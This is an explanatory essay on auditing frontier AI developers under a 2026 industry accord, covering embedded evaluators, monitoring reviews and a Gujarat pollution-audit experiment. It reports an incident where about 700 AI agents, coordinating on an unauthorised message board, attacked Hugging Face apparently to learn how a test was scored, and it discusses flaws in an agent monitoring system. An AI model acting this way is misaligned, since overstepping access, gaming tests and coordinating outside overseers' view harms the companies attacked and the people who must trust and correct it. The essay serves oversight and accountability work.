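Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord, but several other companies with a large stake in AI did not. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments.

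Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considered it a positive step in many ways but thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Basu (2026) was more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

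### The December deadlines

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the government's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and announced deadlines. SpaceX attended for its subsidiary xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review its compliance with the Accord.

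These dates make the Accord easier to check. For example, anyone can ask Nvidia in January who its auditor is. A public deadline also seemed to help after Seoul. But the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will examine, so an auditor hired in December may help write those standards. Desai warns that an evaluator who helped design a company's controls is poorly placed to judge them.

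The government could still punish some kinds of dishonesty. The task force's leaders include FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson. The FTC could pursue a company that falsely claimed an independent auditor had confirmed its safeguards, much as it pursued TRUSTe. The FTC would find it much harder to pursue a company that hires a lenient auditor and reports the result accurately.

### What investigators established about Hugging Face

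The Hugging Face attack gave outsiders an early chance to investigate a serious failure from inside a developer. METR sent two people to OpenAI, and Redwood Research sent one. In August METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Outsiders could hardly have learned this without OpenAI's internal records. Hugging Face could look for traces of the intrusion on its own systems, but those would not show how the agents had organised it. The investigators also read some of the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

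Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators at first had only two days at OpenAI's offices, and eventually six. Each reading one message every 30 seconds for eight hours a day, the three could have read about 17,000 messages in six days, a quarter of the total. So they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report describes as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

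The count of 1,200 agents is therefore probably more reliable than the explanation of their motives. A computer can count the accounts in a log, but explaining why hundreds of agents did something requires judgement about which messages mattered. The investigation also concerned an attack that was already public, so it could not show how many other escapes had gone unnoticed.

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, between 21 July and 11 August. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found the weaknesses that OpenAI says it has since patched. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had staff accompany the two researchers and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove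 sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not disclose what it had removed, so readers can't tell whether it cut a few passwords or the most worrying finding. Both organisations said they expected more openness in future.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The Accord covers only part of this definition, because its auditors have to check whether controls work as the company intends, but not whether they meet an outside standard.

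The paper's four levels of assurance run from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks. Suppose a company claims to monitor everything its agents do. The levels might then work roughly like this:

| Level | What the auditor might do | What a favourable report would support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spend a few weeks reading records that the company selected, and test the monitor | The monitor works on the cases examined, if the company was honest |
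| 2 | Choose its own sample, interview engineers and look at how the whole company uses agents | The claim is probably true, and an innocent mistake would probably have come to light |
| 3 | Get direct access to the monitoring system and compare its records with other evidence | The claim is very likely true, even if some staff were hiding problems |
| 4 | Check continuously, including for computers that the company never mentioned | The company is not hiding a significant number of unmonitored agents |

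The example is only an illustration, but it shows why a six-day visit can't support the highest level. An auditor who examines only the computers the company lists can't know whether the list is complete. Even an auditor who found every computer would have to come back, because the company could add more the next day.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR and Redwood's review of the monitoring system seems to fall between the two. The reviewers could read internal code and speak to staff, but they examined one system for three weeks and could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed it.

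A shared scale like this would fill one of the gaps in the Accord. If every signatory had to state the level of its audit, customers could at least distinguish a week-long policy review from a six-month on-site audit. The scale would not determine which standards the company should meet.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, two weeks before the Accord, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Their pledge was much more demanding than the Accord's.

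The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* quotes the company as saying that embedded evaluators would watch models "take shape in training", follow the decisions about them and talk to staff directly. They would verify that Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments and could report incidents. Because they would work on site, they might notice problems that nobody had thought to mention, which an ordinary audit could miss because it starts from a claim someone has chosen to make.

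The first evaluators come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will test safeguards, red-team models and assess their alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* describes this spending as building capacity.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, though it would prefer government or pooled funding in the long run. Accenture also sells services based on Anthropic's models to business customers, so a dispute with Anthropic could cost it more than the audit fee. Desai thinks assessors should disclose this kind of commercial relationship before they start, though it doesn't mean Faculty's staff will hide anything. Anthropic is also talking to non-profits, including METR, about similar work that the non-profits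 would fund themselves.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November and linked their work to its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
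| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second review is under discussion |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour are good enough | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

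Mowshowitz thinks the four are good choices and their questions worthwhile. But none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. The work with METR is also narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's part looks more like consulting than auditing.

The critics also objected to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI has to approve the employees in advance, and if anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

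Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that managers switched off a monitor for a weekend. If she isn't on the approved list, OpenAI will learn that she has contacted the assessors before she can explain why. Apollo can't publish what she tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. These publication terms are better than those METR and Redwood had in the summer, though the engineer may still decide not to speak.

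Her decision may also depend on what has happened to colleagues. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with an outside organisation. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they could discourage others from speaking openly. The three said the new terms fell well short of Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

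OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The company has good reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who leaves for a competitor could take valuable secrets with them. But an evaluator who may talk only to approved colleagues and can't read the office messages does not have an employee's access. OpenAI could fairly call the four projects useful outside research and a plausible start on its duties under the Accord, but they do not fulfil what Altman promised in September.

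### Auditors who told the truth in Gujarat

Deep access does little good if the auditor has a reason not to report what it finds. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report the results to the state's environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

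Independent measurements showed that this system failed. They found that 59% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while auditors had reported only 7%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Many auditors seem to have charged too little to cover proper measurements.

The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. It made four changes:

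- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of from the plant
- other technicians went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

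The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a moderate change relative to the usual differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

### Why the four changes may have worked

Invented numbers for an auditor who has found a violation show how each change could help. If she reports it, there is a 60% chance that the client will drop her and she will lose future fees worth $10 million, so honesty costs her $6 million on average. If she hides it and the truth comes out, she loses $40 million of business from other clients. Hiding the violation pays as long as

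$40 million × *q* < $6 million, or *q* < 15%,

where *q* is the chance that someone discovers the lie.

Random assignment and central payment prevent the client from dropping her, so the $6 million disappears. Repeat measurements raise *q*. The bonus rewards her directly for telling the truth. In this example, any one of these changes could be enough to make her report the violation.

The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got the first three together. The bonus came a year later, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect, because by then auditors had also had time to learn that someone really would repeat their measurements. Separating the effects would have required several groups with different combinations of changes, and each group would have been much smaller.

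Current proposals for AI mostly copy one change at a time. Anthropic's suggestion of pooled funding resembles the central pool. But if a developer still chose its evaluator, an evaluator who wanted to be chosen again would have some reason to be lenient, whoever paid. The same is true of a non-profit that takes no fee, since it needs the company to invite it back to do more research there.

### What would be different in AI

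An inspector in Gujarat can check an auditor's reading by putting a probe in the same chimney and measuring in the same units. If the two readings are far apart, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied. There is no comparable measurement for Apollo's question of whether a model could secretly work against its developer. Two honest teams could run different tests and reach opposite conclusions, and there is no agreed way to decide which is right.

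A bonus for accuracy is risky if the only way to judge an evaluator is to compare its opinion with a second evaluator's, because the bonus then rewards agreement. Both evaluators might use the same conventional tests and miss the same danger. A repeat test has to use the same versions of the model and the software around it.

Other parts of the work are more like measuring a chimney's emissions. An evaluator can calculate the share of agents' actions that the monitor recorded, stage ten fake escapes and count how many set off the alarm, or check whether the company ran every test it had promised. A second evaluator could repeat these checks on a random sample. The checks are quite close to what the Accord asks its auditors to do, so parts of the Gujarat system could be used there, although passing them wouldn't show that a model was safe.

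Random assignment would be harder because the Accord has only six signatories and few organisations can examine a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had many plants and auditors who could all make the same measurements. The organisations that can examine these models also have different skills. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model, may not be a good substitute for a team that tests computer security. A workable version might assign evaluators at random within each speciality, with rules to stop them from taking secrets to the next company.

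In Gujarat, the auditors' reports also went to a regulator that could punish the plants, whereas under the Accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The directors may act on the reports, but Philadelphia Electric's directors acted on reports about Peach Bottom only after the NRC had closed the plant. An honest report about an AI company might therefore lead to less change than one about a factory.

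### Compulsory audits in Illinois

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Developers covered by the law can't avoid audits by declining to sign, as they can with the Accord, or drop them when they become inconvenient. Careful companies would also no longer be the only ones paying for audits.

Auditors can still be dishonest when audits are mandatory. The factory audits in Gujarat were mandatory, yet most violations went unreported. If developers choose and pay their auditors under SB 315, those auditors will have the same reason to please their clients as the auditors in Gujarat had. California's AB 1405 has independence rules but still lets the company choose its auditor. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say also includes independent third-party evaluation.

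The first audits under the Accord should begin about a year before the Illinois requirement takes effect. That year gives the companies and their auditors time to learn which methods work, and the results could help Illinois recognise a poor audit. It also lets the companies establish what a normal audit looks like. If the norm becomes six weeks on site with access only to approved employees, they will have a good argument in 2028 that the law requires nothing more.
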